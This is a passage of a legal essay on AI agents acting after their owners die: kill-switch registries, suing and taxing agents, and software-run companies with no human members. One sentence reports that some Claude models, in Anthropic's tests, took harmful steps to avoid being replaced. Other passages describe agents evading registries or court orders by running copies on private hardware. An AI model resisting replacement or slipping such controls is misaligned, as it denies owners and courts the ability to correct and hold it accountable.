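
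### Proving a death to software

Both designs depend on a program detecting that somebody has died. It is easier to detect that someone is alive, because they can sign a message with their private key. To detect a death, the program has to rely on reports from other people or infer it from the person's silence.

The Afterlife Delegation Protocol lets anybody who puts down a deposit file a claim that an owner has died. Official registries, witnesses chosen in the will, and missed check-ins can all provide evidence for the claim, and the weaker the evidence, the longer others have to challenge it. Any authenticated sign of life defeats the claim and costs the claimant the deposit. Hu and Long admit that the system would eventually declare some missing people dead who are still alive. It could also treat a dead owner as alive for years if a thief who had stolen the owner's key, or an agent with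 access to it, kept sending signs of life.

Courts make mistakes about death as well. In England, a court can declare a missing person dead if nobody has known them to be alive for seven years. But if the person comes back, the court can vary its declaration and may order the return of some of the property. A blockchain transfer usually has no such remedy. Software should therefore pause when an owner goes silent and leave any change of ownership to a court or registry. An owner who was only in hospital would then lose a few weeks of trading, rather than risk losing everything the agent holds.

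### Authority that expires by default

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system called Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which an agent loses its authority unless somebody maintains that authority. An owner would enter each agent in an independent registry that ties it to at least one identified legal person. Ambiguous ownership "is not a permissible registry state", so nobody could register an agent set up to act on its own behalf.

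The owner would also sign a mandate, written partly in ordinary language and partly in code, that set out what the agent could do. A separate program would check each legally significant act beforehand, then allow it, refuse it or refer it, for instance to a responsible person. When dealing with another business, the agent would present a digital credential with an expiry date. The mandate could also require the agent to "call home" by contacting the system that holds its current legal status. If the agent missed more calls than the mandate allowed, it would lose its authority, and every participating business would refuse to deal with it.

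Suppose the map dealer had to renew the credential in person every seven days, and last did so on 30 May 2028. It would expire on 6 June. The agent could still buy the sea chart on 3 June, but the sellers of the globe and the town plan would turn it away. The estate's share of the overpayments would fall from €6,000 to €4,000, and no seller would have a contract that might not be binding. A shorter period would also prevent the sea chart purchase, but it would stop the agent whenever the dealer went on holiday.

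Regular checks that the owner is alive work only if a living person has to respond. An agent that contacts a server every night and gets an automatic answer could pass every check for years after its owner's death. Blycha and colleagues avoid this flaw in an example where an agent must call five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy, and buys none if nobody answers. The mandate would also need to name a deputy to take the difficult decisions that the agent would otherwise refer to its dead owner.

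Stopping everything at once can cause harm too. A customer may have paid for a map that the agent has not yet sent. The proposal lets an owner narrow an agent's powers instead of cancelling them. The best default after a death would be close to the French rule, with the agent completing the deals it has already made and starting no new ones.

Cancelling the credential would not always protect the estate, because the agent's apparent authority can outlast the credential. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v. Nunn* (1879), in which an English court held a man liable for purchases made after he became insane by someone he had presented as his agent, because the trader had no notice of his insanity. They propose sending the cancellation directly to the other business's software and agreeing in advance that this counts as notice. Legislation would have to settle whether an entry in the registry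 is notice to everybody else.

The proposal's biggest gap is that somebody could run an agent outside the system on private hardware, and it could trade with anyone who did not check the registry. The benefit therefore depends on how many businesses take part, and the simulations meant to measure that benefit are still running. Governments would also have to extend their digital identity schemes, none of which covers agents yet. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever recognise an agent without a living principal as a person, although it says the system could attach duties to an agent recognised this way without a redesign.

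### An office that outlives its holders

Centuries ago, English law had to deal with the deaths of parsons, who held their church's land while in office. The land had to go to the next parson instead of the dead parson's children, so lawyers came to treat the office itself as a legal person with one member at a time, called a corporation sole. The Crown is a corporation sole, and so are the bishops of the Church of England and an English official called the Public Trustee. If the map dealer had lived in London and died without a will, the Public Trustee would formally have owned her agent until a court appointed an administrator for the estate.

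In 1900 the legal historian F. W. Maitland pointed out a weakness in this idea. Nobody owned the land between one parson and the next, so the office failed to bridge the gap it was meant to cover. Parliament fixed this in section 180 of the Law of Property Act 1925. Property now passes to the next holder, and a contract made with the office during a vacancy takes effect, once someone fills the office, as if there had been no vacancy. But the new holder may disclaim the contract. That would be a poor rule for nineteen days of automated trading, because it would again let one side keep the good bargains and refuse the rest.

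The dealer could not set up a corporation sole for her shop, because only a statute or a similar act of the state can create one. A company would work better. If it owned the agent and the stock, her death would not affect its trades, and no one would need to ask who had notice of it. Her shares would pass to her executor. Under the standard articles for small British companies, if a death leaves a company with no shareholders and no directors, the executor can appoint a director. The executor would still have to find out that the agent existed, but the sellers would have a solvent buyer until then.

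If AI agents could hold rights, the agent would also be a legal agent. The notice rule would apply to it directly, and it could be liable from its own money for trading without authority. Hu and Fangting point out that such a legal person could be taxed, sued and made bankrupt, but could also inherit. The corporation sole would then be useful for succession from one model to another. If the office of buyer for the shop owned the bank account and owed the debts, a newer model could replace Sonnet 4.5 in that office as one bishop replaces another, and no court would have to decide whether it was the same agent. But somebody would have to appoint each holder, and choose one when several copies were available. After the owner's death, that power would still have to belong to a person who could be found.

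## Where an agent with no body lives: serving, suing and taxing it

Anyone who wants to sue over an agent's bad deal also has to find a person to sue and work out where that person is. The papers that begin a lawsuit must be delivered somewhere, a step called service of process. The court needs power over the defendant, called personal jurisdiction, which usually depends on the defendant's links with the court's territory. If the two sides live in different countries, the judge has to decide which country's law applies. Location also matters for tax, because a government normally taxes foreigners only on income connected with its territory.

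As long as the law treats agents as things, the owner's location usually determines where to serve papers, sue and collect tax. A buyer who wants to sue the map dealer over something her agent sold can have the papers delivered to the dealer's shop in Chicago, wherever the agent was running. These questions are harder to settle when nobody can find the owner, and would be too if the agent itself were the defendant.

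### Tests made for bodies

The oldest test of a court's power over a defendant is physical presence. In England and most American states, a claimant can sue a visitor in the local court by handing them the papers during their stay, however short. In 1972 the English Court of Appeal let the Maharanee of Baroda sue a Paris art dealer over a painting sold to her as a Boucher because her lawyers had served him at the Ascot races.

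Domicile is more lasting. English law gives every child a domicile at birth, usually the father's, and an adult can change it by moving to another country intending to stay permanently. Habitual residence, which is common in European and international rules, is roughly the place where a person's life is centred. Judges determine it by considering the person's length of stay, home, work and family.

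Tax laws often count the days a person spends in a country. A foreigner generally becomes a US tax resident by spending at least 31 days there in a year and reaching 183 on a weighted count. Each day this year counts in full, each day last year as a third, and each day of the year before as a sixth. Someone who spends 122 days there every year reaches 183, while 120 days a year gives only 180. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also includes a 183-day limit for visiting employees in its model tax treaty (2025).

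Software has no parents, home or family, so it cannot have a domicile or a habitual residence in the ordinary sense. It does have a kind of presence, because each calculation runs on a processor somewhere, but the provider decides which data centre handles each message. If the provider sent some of an agent's work to Ireland and some to Virginia every day of the year, a day count would make the agent resident in both countries. When a person is resident in two countries, tax treaties compare their permanent homes, their personal and economic ties, the places where they usually stay, and their nationalities. Little of this would help with an agent, so the two tax offices would have to negotiate, which is the treaties' last resort.

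If a legislature recognised agents as it recognises human beings, judges would need a substitute for these facts. They could use the owner's home, the developer's headquarters or the data centre, but these may be in three different countries.

The choice of law is easier because the rules already provide for businesses. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, the parties can choose which law governs their contract. If they don't, the law of the seller's habitual residence governs a sale of goods. The regulation defines a company's habitual residence as the place of its central administration, and an individual trader's as their principal place of business. When the copy of the map dealer's agent buys from a dealer in Antwerp, Belgian law applies by default, wherever the copy is running.

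### A lawsuit delivered through a chat box

An American court has already had to deal with a defendant that had no address, though it was not an AI system. Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group of people who control software and shared funds by voting with digital tokens. It had no office, and its members were mostly anonymous.

Ooki DAO's software let anyone with an Ethereum wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner first ran it through a company, bZeroX. In August 2021 they transferred the administrator keys, which could change the code, suspend trading and pay out funds, to the token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders hoped this would put the software beyond the reach of regulators. On 22 September 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO for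 running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check its customers' identities.

The CFTC could find no address for Ooki DAO and nobody authorized to accept the court papers, so it sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) approved this method on 3 October. Four groups from the cryptocurrency world objected: the lawyers' community LeXpunK, the DeFi Education Fund, and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Judge William Orrick answered them on 20 December in the court's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

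Groups that filed amicus briefs argued that Ooki DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Judge Orrick replied that the CFTC was suing the token holders as a group. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys to the protocol, so it could also sue the group that used them next.

The objectors also denied that the token holders were an unincorporated association, which California defines as two or more people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. They argued that people who cast different votes at different times had not consented to anything together, and that California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations. Orrick held that the members had to consent only to joining, and that anyone who did not want a vote could sell the tokens or give them away. He found that the gang cases did not apply because running a trading platform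 is lawful for those who follow the regulations.

The objection to the method of service was harder to resolve. If an association has no designated agent, California law lets a court order delivery to a named member, with a copy mailed to the association's last known address. The CFTC had settled with Bean and Kistner on the day it sued, so the objectors said it knew whom to serve. At the hearing, the CFTC said both men still held tokens, and Orrick ordered it to serve them as well. But he concluded that the provision could not apply to an association that had never had an address. He relied instead on a general rule that permits any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice".

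Orrick found that the chat box and forum met this standard. In *Rio Properties* (2002), a federal appeals court had allowed service by email on a gambling business that gave the public no other way to contact it, and a New York court later allowed a summons by Facebook. Ooki DAO's token holders usually discussed proposals in the forum before voting, so a notice there was likely to reach at least some of them. It evidently did, because members debated the lawsuit in the forum, the organisation's Twitter account discussed it, and there was an informal vote on how to respond.

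This reasoning would not always apply to an AI agent. A language model answering the chat box might reply to the CFTC without telling anyone. The forum was better evidence of notice, because people read it and reacted. A court that allows service by message to an agent should therefore require some sign that a person has seen the papers, or at least proof that the owner set up the agent to pass such messages on.

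Nobody defended the case, and according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, appearing in court could have marked a person as a member. Orrick granted the CFTC's request in June 2023, in the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). The statute allowed service anywhere in the United States, so the CFTC only had to show that Ooki DAO had sufficient contacts with the country as a whole. Token holders had voted while in the United States, the founders had promoted or worked on the platform from there, and Americans could use it. An agent with no people behind it would have only the last of these contacts.

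The penalty was $643,542, $214,514 for each of three violations. The order also banned Ooki DAO from trading and required its website to be taken down. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also covered companies that provided web hosting or domain-name registration. Those companies have offices where an official can deliver an order, which may matter more in practice than a penalty that nobody has come forward to pay. The judgment is a weak precedent on the merits, because a court entering a default judgment takes the claimant's factual allegations as true. The ruling on service is a stronger precedent, because four well-funded opponents had argued against it.

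### Members who can be found

Private claimants have pursued members as well as the organisation itself. In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an investor sued an organisation that runs a service on Ethereum and keeps a percentage of its users' rewards. Judge Vince Chhabria held that the complaint alleged enough to treat Lido DAO as a general partnership. Under California's definition, quoted in the law firm Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership".

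A general partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had complained in the Ooki case that the CFTC had not identified any individuals who were liable. In the Lido case both were defendants, and Chhabria refused to dismiss the claim that they were partners. He did dismiss the claim against another investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens. A court in southern California had already allowed a similar partnership claim in 2023 against bZx DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, according to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*.

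These rulings decided only whether the complaints could go ahead, so the organisations might still have won at trial. Even so, the rulings give token holders reason to worry. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that later token buyers could take on potentially limitless liability for old debts, and recommends forming a proper legal entity.

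If two friends ran a trading agent together and shared the profits, the same rule could make them partners, and a claimant could serve either one. The rule would add nothing to a claim against a sole owner, who is liable anyway. It would not help against an agent whose owner had died or never existed, because a partnership needs at least two persons.

### What companies have instead of a home

Like AI agents, companies have no bodies, and courts have been working out where they live for more than a century. In *De Beers v. Howe* (1906), Lord Loreburn said that a company "cannot eat or sleep, but it can keep house and do business". The tests used in place of a physical home depend either on a register or on where people make decisions.

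Registration is the simplest way to locate an entity with no body. A company always has a place of incorporation, and the law can require an address there. A Delaware corporation must have a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. If the registered agent resigns and the corporation does not name another within 30 days, the state cancels its charter. If a claimant cannot serve the registered agent despite reasonable efforts, the court can allow service through Delaware's Secretary of State. Britain requires a registered office where papers would be expected to reach somebody acting for the company, so an empty room with a letterbox is not enough.

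American federal courts also use the "nerve center" test from *Hertz v. Friend* (2010) to find a corporation's principal place of business, which helps determine its state citizenship and therefore whether they can hear a case. Employees had sued the car rental company in California. The Supreme Court declined to compare how much business Hertz did in each state, and held that the principal place of business is where a corporation's senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities, normally its headquarters. To prevent manipulation, the Court added that judges should not accept "a bare office with a computer" as the nerve center.

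The British test of central management and control comes from *De Beers*. The company was registered in South Africa, where it mined its diamonds and held its shareholders' meetings. But most of the directors lived in England, and the board settled the important matters in London, such as diamond sales contracts and the use of profits. The House of Lords held that the company was resident in Britain for tax. A company registered in Britain is now generally tax resident there whoever runs it, so the test matters mainly for foreign companies.

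Suppose a competitor of the map dealer lives in Austin, Texas, and trades through an agent that runs on servers in Dublin. The competitor is the only shareholder, director and officer of the Delaware corporation that owns the business.

| Test | If she makes the main decisions | If she leaves every decision to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Delaware | Delaware |
| Registered agent | Delaware | Delaware, while somebody pays the fee |
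| Nerve center | Texas | Probably Texas, as she is still the only officer |
| Central management and control | Texas | Unclear |

Courts in Delaware and Texas could normally hear any claim against the corporation, because it is at home in both. Courts in other states could hear only claims connected with its activities there. The servers would not make the corporation a resident of Ireland. If the competitor moved to London and kept making the main decisions there, Britain could claim the corporation as a tax resident, subject to its treaty with the United States.

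The last column is harder because *De Beers* concerns where people actually exercise control, and an unused power to intervene may not count. The owner's approval of the agent's proposals would probably be enough if she considered them. In *Wood v. Holden* (2006) the English Court of Appeal treated a Dutch company as resident in the Netherlands even though its managers had followed a plan drawn up by accountants in Britain, because they had made the decision themselves. An owner who never reads the proposals makes no decision, whether in Texas or elsewhere.

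Treating the data centre as the seat of control would be a mistake, because customers can often choose a data centre from a menu, so a company could move its tax residence in an afternoon. Some countries also consider where executives work. In the OECD's 2025 update, Hungary reserved the right to take into account where the chief executive and other senior executives usually carry on their activities. That test would give no answer for a company run entirely by software. The place of incorporation always gives an answer, but the founders choose it, often for tax reasons. The best rule for a company run by software would be to serve and sue it where it is incorporated and tax it according to where its customers are.

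### When a server creates a taxable presence

A country may also tax part of the profits of a company that resides elsewhere. Most tax treaties follow the OECD model, which allows this only if the company has a permanent establishment in the country. That usually means a fixed place of business through which the company operates, such as an office or a shop, or a person there who regularly makes contracts for it.

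The OECD's commentary has long distinguished between websites and servers. A website is software and data, so it has no location that could be a place of business. A server is a machine in a particular place, and can be a permanent establishment even if nobody works there. Three further conditions limit this:

- The company must have the server at its own disposal, for instance by owning or leasing it and operating it. Paying a hosting company to run a website on its machines is normally not enough.
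- The server must stay in one place long enough to count as fixed.
- It must do more than preparatory or auxiliary work. Displaying a catalogue or relaying messages would not be enough, but concluding sales, taking payment and delivering digital products automatically could be.

If the Austin competitor rents computing power from a cloud provider in Dublin, her corporation therefore has no taxable presence in Ireland. If the corporation owns a server there, operates it for years and lets the agent conclude sales on it, it may have a taxable presence. British tax officials disagree with this part of the commentary and do not regard a server alone as a permanent establishment.

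Even in Ireland the tax bill would be small. The OECD's method of dividing profits gives most weight to places where people carry out the important functions, and nobody works at the server. Suppose the corporation earns $400,000 a year, and the Irish tax office attributes to the server a routine return of 8% on its yearly costs of $30,000. The office could then tax $2,400 of profit, and at Ireland's 12.5% rate for trading profits the tax would be $300. The more of the work software does by itself, the less profit this method assigns to the place where the software runs.

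The OECD's update, adopted on 18 November 2025, changed the guidance on permanent establishments mainly for home working and natural resources. If someone works from a home abroad for less than half of their working time over twelve months, the home is generally not a place of business of their employer. At half or more, the result depends on the facts, especially whether the employer has a commercial reason for the person to be in that country. In one OECD example, an employee who works from home 30% of the time creates no taxable presence. In another, an employee works from home 80% of the time and regularly visits local clients, and the home is a permanent establishment.

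A company that uses agents may owe tax where their human supervisors work from home, even if the agents do most of the work. Suppose the corporation employs somebody in Cork who works from home four days out of five, approving the agent's larger purchases. If the corporation agreed to Cork only to keep a good employee, there would be no commercial reason for the employee to work there. If the employee also handled calls from European customers when it was night in Texas, there might be one, because the guidance mentions real-time contact with customers in other time zones. A difference in time zones is not enough by itself.

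The rule on people who make contracts for a company did not change. Mondaq, which publishes commentary by professional firms, notes that the rule still needs a separate analysis under existing principles. A salesperson in Dublin who regularly negotiates contracts for the corporation could create a taxable presence there. The commentary excludes websites from this rule because a website is not a person, and the same reasoning covers an AI agent that regularly negotiates contracts. If the law made the agent a legal person, that reason would no longer apply, and the tax office would have to decide which country the agent was acting in.

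### Suing the thing itself

Ships posed a similar problem long before software did. They can cause great damage, and their owners may live abroad or hide behind other companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself, in an action *in rem* (Latin for "against a thing"). A court officer arrests the ship in port. The owner usually offers a guarantee to get it released, and the lawsuit continues. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimants from the proceeds.

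Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, propose extending this idea to AI agents with no identifiable owner. They reject the simpler rule that every agent must have a responsible human or company, because owners die or hide. Under their proposal, a court could hold the agent itself liable, seize the money it operates with and "arrest" its core software. They think this does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, since nobody thought ships were conscious either.

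The comparison with ships has limits. A ship can be in only one place, so it cannot sail once a marshal has chained it to a dock. If a court ordered a hosting company to stop an agent's session, a copy could carry on elsewhere with the same memory and the only key to the money. Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it to an owner closing an indebted company and opening a new one. A court can also auction a ship, but it might find little of value to seize from an agent except its money, because the agent's weights usually belong to its developer or are free to download.

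In *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, an English case decided in 1997, the House of Lords rejected the idea that a ship is a separate defendant and treated its owners as the real parties from the moment of service. On this view, arresting a ship puts pressure on its owners, so arrest would not work against an agent if nobody behind it wanted it back.

An American law on domain names is a closer precedent than the ship. Since 1999, a trademark owner who cannot find or sue the holder of an infringing domain name has been able to sue the name itself, in the district where its registrar or registry is located. The court can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages. This works because a company with an address controls the register. Leibo and colleagues similarly suggest requiring agents to hold a registered title to take part in the economy. A court could revoke the title, and providers of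 AI models would refuse to serve an agent without one. They also suggest requiring registered capital or insurance, so that there would be money to seize. Agents on private hardware could avoid these checks, as they could avoid the registry that Blycha and colleagues propose.

### Property without a location

An action against a thing also requires the thing to be within the court's territory. A ship has a physical location, but a cryptocurrency token is only an entry on a blockchain, which has no single location. The Law Commission of England and Wales made proposals for such cases in a June 2025 consultation, which it describes in *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law*.

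According to EAPIL's *Law Commission's Consultation Paper on Digital Assets/ETDs and PIL* (2025), a post on a blog for specialists in cross-border law, the Law Commission would stop trying to decide where a token is located. Property claims would go to the court of the place where somebody can control the token when the claim begins. That might be where the person with the private key is, or where somebody controls the network's software. Victims who lose access to an online account usable from anywhere should sue in the defendant's home court where possible.

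Control is a useful test of where an agent's money is, because a judge can order whoever has control to hand the money over. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes new non-binding guidance by lawyers and technologists on how control arises in practice. If the map dealer has the key to her agent's wallet, the money is in effect wherever she is. If an agent generated its key inside a sealed processor and nobody else has it, a court would have to look for whoever can switch off the machine, and that person can stop the agent from spending but cannot recover the money.

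For networks with no central control, the Commission suggests a more radical approach to cases it calls "omniterritorial", where no country's law is appropriate or every country's law is equally so. Judges would aim for a just result instead of looking for one applicable law, considering what the parties legitimately expected and perhaps the terms of the software they had agreed to use. The EAPIL post objects that judges must apply the existing choice-of-law rules unless Parliament tells them otherwise, and doubts that they will adopt rules that nobody has written yet. The Commission prefers to leave this to the courts for now and says its final report is due in 2026.

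Courts can often still choose a national law. A London court ruled that Chinese law must decide whether fraud victims are owed a share of more than £5 billion in cryptocurrency seized in Britain, according to Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim*. The tokens had no obvious location, but the victims had lost their money in China. Most disputes about AI agents will also involve a human victim in a known place, so the omniterritorial approach should rarely be needed.

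The Commission's proposal for information orders could be more useful. A victim of cryptocurrency fraud or hacking who did not yet know whom to sue could ask an English court to make somebody, such as an exchange, reveal who was responsible or where the tokens had gone. The victim would have to show that the case was strong enough, that the order was necessary, that other routes were impossible or unreasonable, and that there was a connection with England and Wales. A similar order against a hosting company could identify the customer who pays for an anonymous agent. However, the EAPIL post notes that a foreign company might have to break its own country's confidentiality law to obey.

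If agents became legal persons, a legislature could spare claimants this search by requiring each one to have a registered agent, as Delaware does for corporations. The registered agent could also be the representative who handles the AI agent's claims during a pause. If the registered agent resigned and nobody named a replacement within 30 days, the AI agent would lose its registration and its right to trade. Unregistered copies would also have to be barred from trading, or an agent could avoid a lawsuit by moving its business to a copy with no address.

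## Whether software can make binding decisions: the company with no members

A registered agent can accept a lawsuit for a company, but somebody also has to sign the company's contracts and decide whether to settle. Rules on capacity and authority determine who can do so, and they have always led back to a human being, sometimes through several layers of companies. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this is no longer necessary, because a person could set up a company, put software in charge and then leave the company.

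### What capacity rules do

Some of these rules protect people who may not understand a bargain. If a 15-year-old in Chicago buys a $400 map from a dealer, the teenager can usually cancel the sale and get the money back, but the dealer cannot cancel it. Adults who cannot understand a contract because of illness or injury have a similar right. This is hard on honest sellers, who may not know a customer's age or state of mind, but courts accept that to protect children.

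Other rules determine who can make binding commitments for an organisation, so that people dealing with it know who has that authority. A director can usually sell the company's warehouse, but a receptionist cannot, even if the receptionist knows more about property.

Acting for someone else requires little legal capacity. Chopra and White point out in *Artificial Agents* that under English and American law, a child who cannot make a contract for herself can make one for an adult. Roman slaves, who were not legal persons, made contracts for their masters. But the person acting must understand what kind of act they are performing. Chopra and White think the law would have to adapt this requirement before software without human-like intelligence could be a legal agent.

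### Contracts that no human has reviewed

American legislators made a program's own legal capacity irrelevant. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that covers contracts made by software. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The parties to the contract are the people or companies that use the programs. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 forbids courts to reject a contract solely because a program took part, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

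In 1999 the uniform act's drafters were thinking mainly of software that followed preset rules. But in their official comments they noted that programs might one day act autonomously, and invited courts to interpret the act accordingly. The act should therefore cover the map dealer's agent. It also lets someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a program, such as ordering ten maps instead of one, cancel if the program gave them no chance to correct it and they report it promptly. The program's owner has no matching right.

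Other law decides whether strange terms are binding. Suppose the dealer's agent agrees to pay a seller in Ohio $9,000 for an atlas worth $900. Chopra and White compare several ways of treating the software, which lead to different results:

| How the law treats the software | Does the dealer owe $9,000? | Could the seller sue the software? |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool, whatever it does | Yes, though she might recover the loss from its developer | No |
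| As a tool, if the seller could reasonably believe she would agree | Probably not | No |
| As her legal agent, but not a person | Only if the purchase was within its actual or apparent authority | No |
| As her legal agent and a person | Only if the purchase was within its actual or apparent authority | Yes, for acting without authority |

American courts would probably release the dealer if the seller knew the price was absurd, because a buyer can generally escape a contract over a mistake that the other side had reason to know about. The case is harder if the seller also used a program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled them, and B2C2, the customer whose program had profited, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2. It looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program,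 and found that he had not expected anyone to trade by mistake. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but a language model settles on a price during the negotiation, and its owner may never have thought about prices.

### Solum's trustee

In all these cases, a human or a company is behind the program. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether software could serve as a trustee itself. He imagined a program that first advises a human trustee on investments and later runs the trust while the human signs the papers. Finally, the person setting up the trust leaves out the human to save the trustee's fee and avoid the risk of embezzlement.

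Solum considered the objection that a trustee needs judgment because circumstances change in ways the trust document did not cover, some choices are moral ones, and somebody has to decide whether to settle a lawsuit. He replied that a simple trust calls for little discretion, and that its terms could refer difficult decisions to a human. He treated whether a program could learn to make such decisions itself as a question about its abilities.

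Solum also considered accountability. A careless trustee has to pay for the loss, and software has nothing to pay with. Solum suggested insurance, which Kurki (2019) also mentions in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*. Nobody can imprison a program, but the same is true of companies, which already serve as trustees. Solum thought a program would be less likely to steal.

Insurance is the strongest of these replies because human trustees already buy it, although an insurer would want some years of loss records before setting a price. The reply about theft looks weaker than it did in 1992. In Anthropic's tests, some Claude models took harmful steps to avoid being replaced, so an agent might misuse a trust's money even if it had no wish to be rich. If a human makes every difficult decision, that human holds much of the power that the law holds trustees accountable for.

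Solum advised leaving the wider question of personhood until everyday dealings with AI raised it. Bayern thought the law would then lag behind events, so he looked for a method that did not require anyone to decide how intelligent a program must be.

### Forming a company and leaving it

Bayern's method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form of business. Its owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. They govern it through an operating agreement, a private contract that they do not have to file with the state. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

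1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The law still treats the software as property, but the company can own a house, sign a lease and sue, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to whatever the software decides. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call the idea behind this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. An operating agreement can tie a company's actions to a program's output, just as a contract can tie a payment to a thermometer reading or a share index.

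The software does not need to be intelligent. Yampolskiy (2018) complains in *Human Indignity* that a few lines of code would be enough, and he thinks it degrading that trivial software could gain rights that some humans lack. Bayern sees the lack of an intelligence test as an advantage, but he expects a fully independent company to need some way of hiring a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, as Ooki DAO did.

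The map dealer could follow these steps when she retires. The company could own the stock, the agent's log and the copyright in its instructions, and pay people to pack and post maps. It could not own the model weights, which belong to Anthropic, so it would need an account with a provider willing to serve it. To avoid this dependence, a founder could use a model with downloadable weights.

### When a company without members dissolves

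The last step is the controversial one, since many states dissolve an LLC that has no members. Wyoming does so after 90 consecutive days, according to Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes*. The District of Columbia has the same period, but people who have acquired the right to most of the company's payouts can avoid dissolution by agreeing to bring in a new member, according to Counsel Stack's *District of Columbia Statutes*. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement. Virginia, according to Bayern, lets an LLC start without members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last member.

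| Law | If the dealer withdraws on 1 March 2029 |
|---|---|
| Wyoming | The company dissolves on 30 May 2029 |
| District of Columbia | The company dissolves on 30 May 2029, unless a new member joins |
| New York | The company dissolves on 28 August 2029, unless the operating agreement sets another date |
| Virginia | The statute sets no default date, on Bayern's reading |

Bayern argues that the 90-day rule is also only a default. Wyoming and the District of Columbia follow a uniform act. Under its official comment, an agreement can change any cause of dissolution except dissolution by a court or a state official. The District's list of what an operating agreement may not vary, published by the D.C. Law Library, also includes only those two causes. On this reading, the dealer could replace the 90 days with 900 years.

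The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that a company without members is no longer a company, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern's argument is stronger here, because the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute describes companies that continue for a time without members. But Scherer also argues, more broadly, that legislators never intended such a result. The exceptions seem meant to give an executor time to find a new owner after the only member dies, and a judge could fairly refuse to stretch them to 900 years.

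Bayern answers that a judge would face the question only in a concrete dispute. Suppose a robot controls a company that buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. He doubts that the neighbours would have any claim, and asks who would get the house if a court dissolved the company. But a supplier whom the company could not pay would have more at stake, and a good reason to argue that the founder never really left. Bayern also notes that a dissolved company survives while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years. Winding up means selling the stock and paying the debts, however, so the dealer's agent could not go on building a map business.

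The founder can avoid the dispute by forming two companies, A and B, with the same operating agreement, making each a member of the other, and then withdrawing from both. Each company then has one member, as the statutes require, and no human belongs to either. Two corporations that own each other normally cannot vote those shares, because managers could use the votes to entrench themselves, but LLC statutes generally have no such rule.

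Bayern also describes a company whose 1,000 human members cannot interfere with its software. They are chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join, and 990 must agree to any interference. Twenty promise in advance to vote no, although eleven would be enough to block it.

German lawyers have debated ownerless companies since 1915. A German limited company can lose its last owner if, for instance, it inherits its own shares. Bayern and colleagues report that most scholars think such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. Either way, German law requires its managing director to be a human being with full legal capacity.

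### Human directors in Delaware

Corporations, which have shareholders and a board, seem to have a stronger safeguard. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person. In Britain, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only one human director, and the others can be companies. A human director owes duties to the company, can go to prison for fraud, and gives investigators somebody to question.

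The Delaware rule applies only if there is a board. Section 141 also provides that a board manages the corporation unless its certificate of incorporation states otherwise. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it (*Algorithmic Entities*, 2018). Delaware granted the charter. LoPucki then filed the annual tax report for 2016 without naming a director, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing.

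The registry did not stop LoPucki's experiment, but that is weaker evidence of how a judge would rule, since registry staff check forms and fees and leave disputes about validity to the courts. LoPucki was also the human behind the LLC. But the software could control such an LLC through its operating agreement, so a corporation that must have human directors could end up without any.

### LoPucki's case against companies run by software

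LoPucki, also a law professor, doubts that an LLC can last without members, but agrees that two companies can own each other. He considers the result a threat to humanity. A program can demand a ransom in Bitcoin without owning a company, but it cannot easily rent an office, open a bank account or sue. It could invent a human identity, but that is a crime, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. A company is a real legal person and can send a different employee to every meeting.

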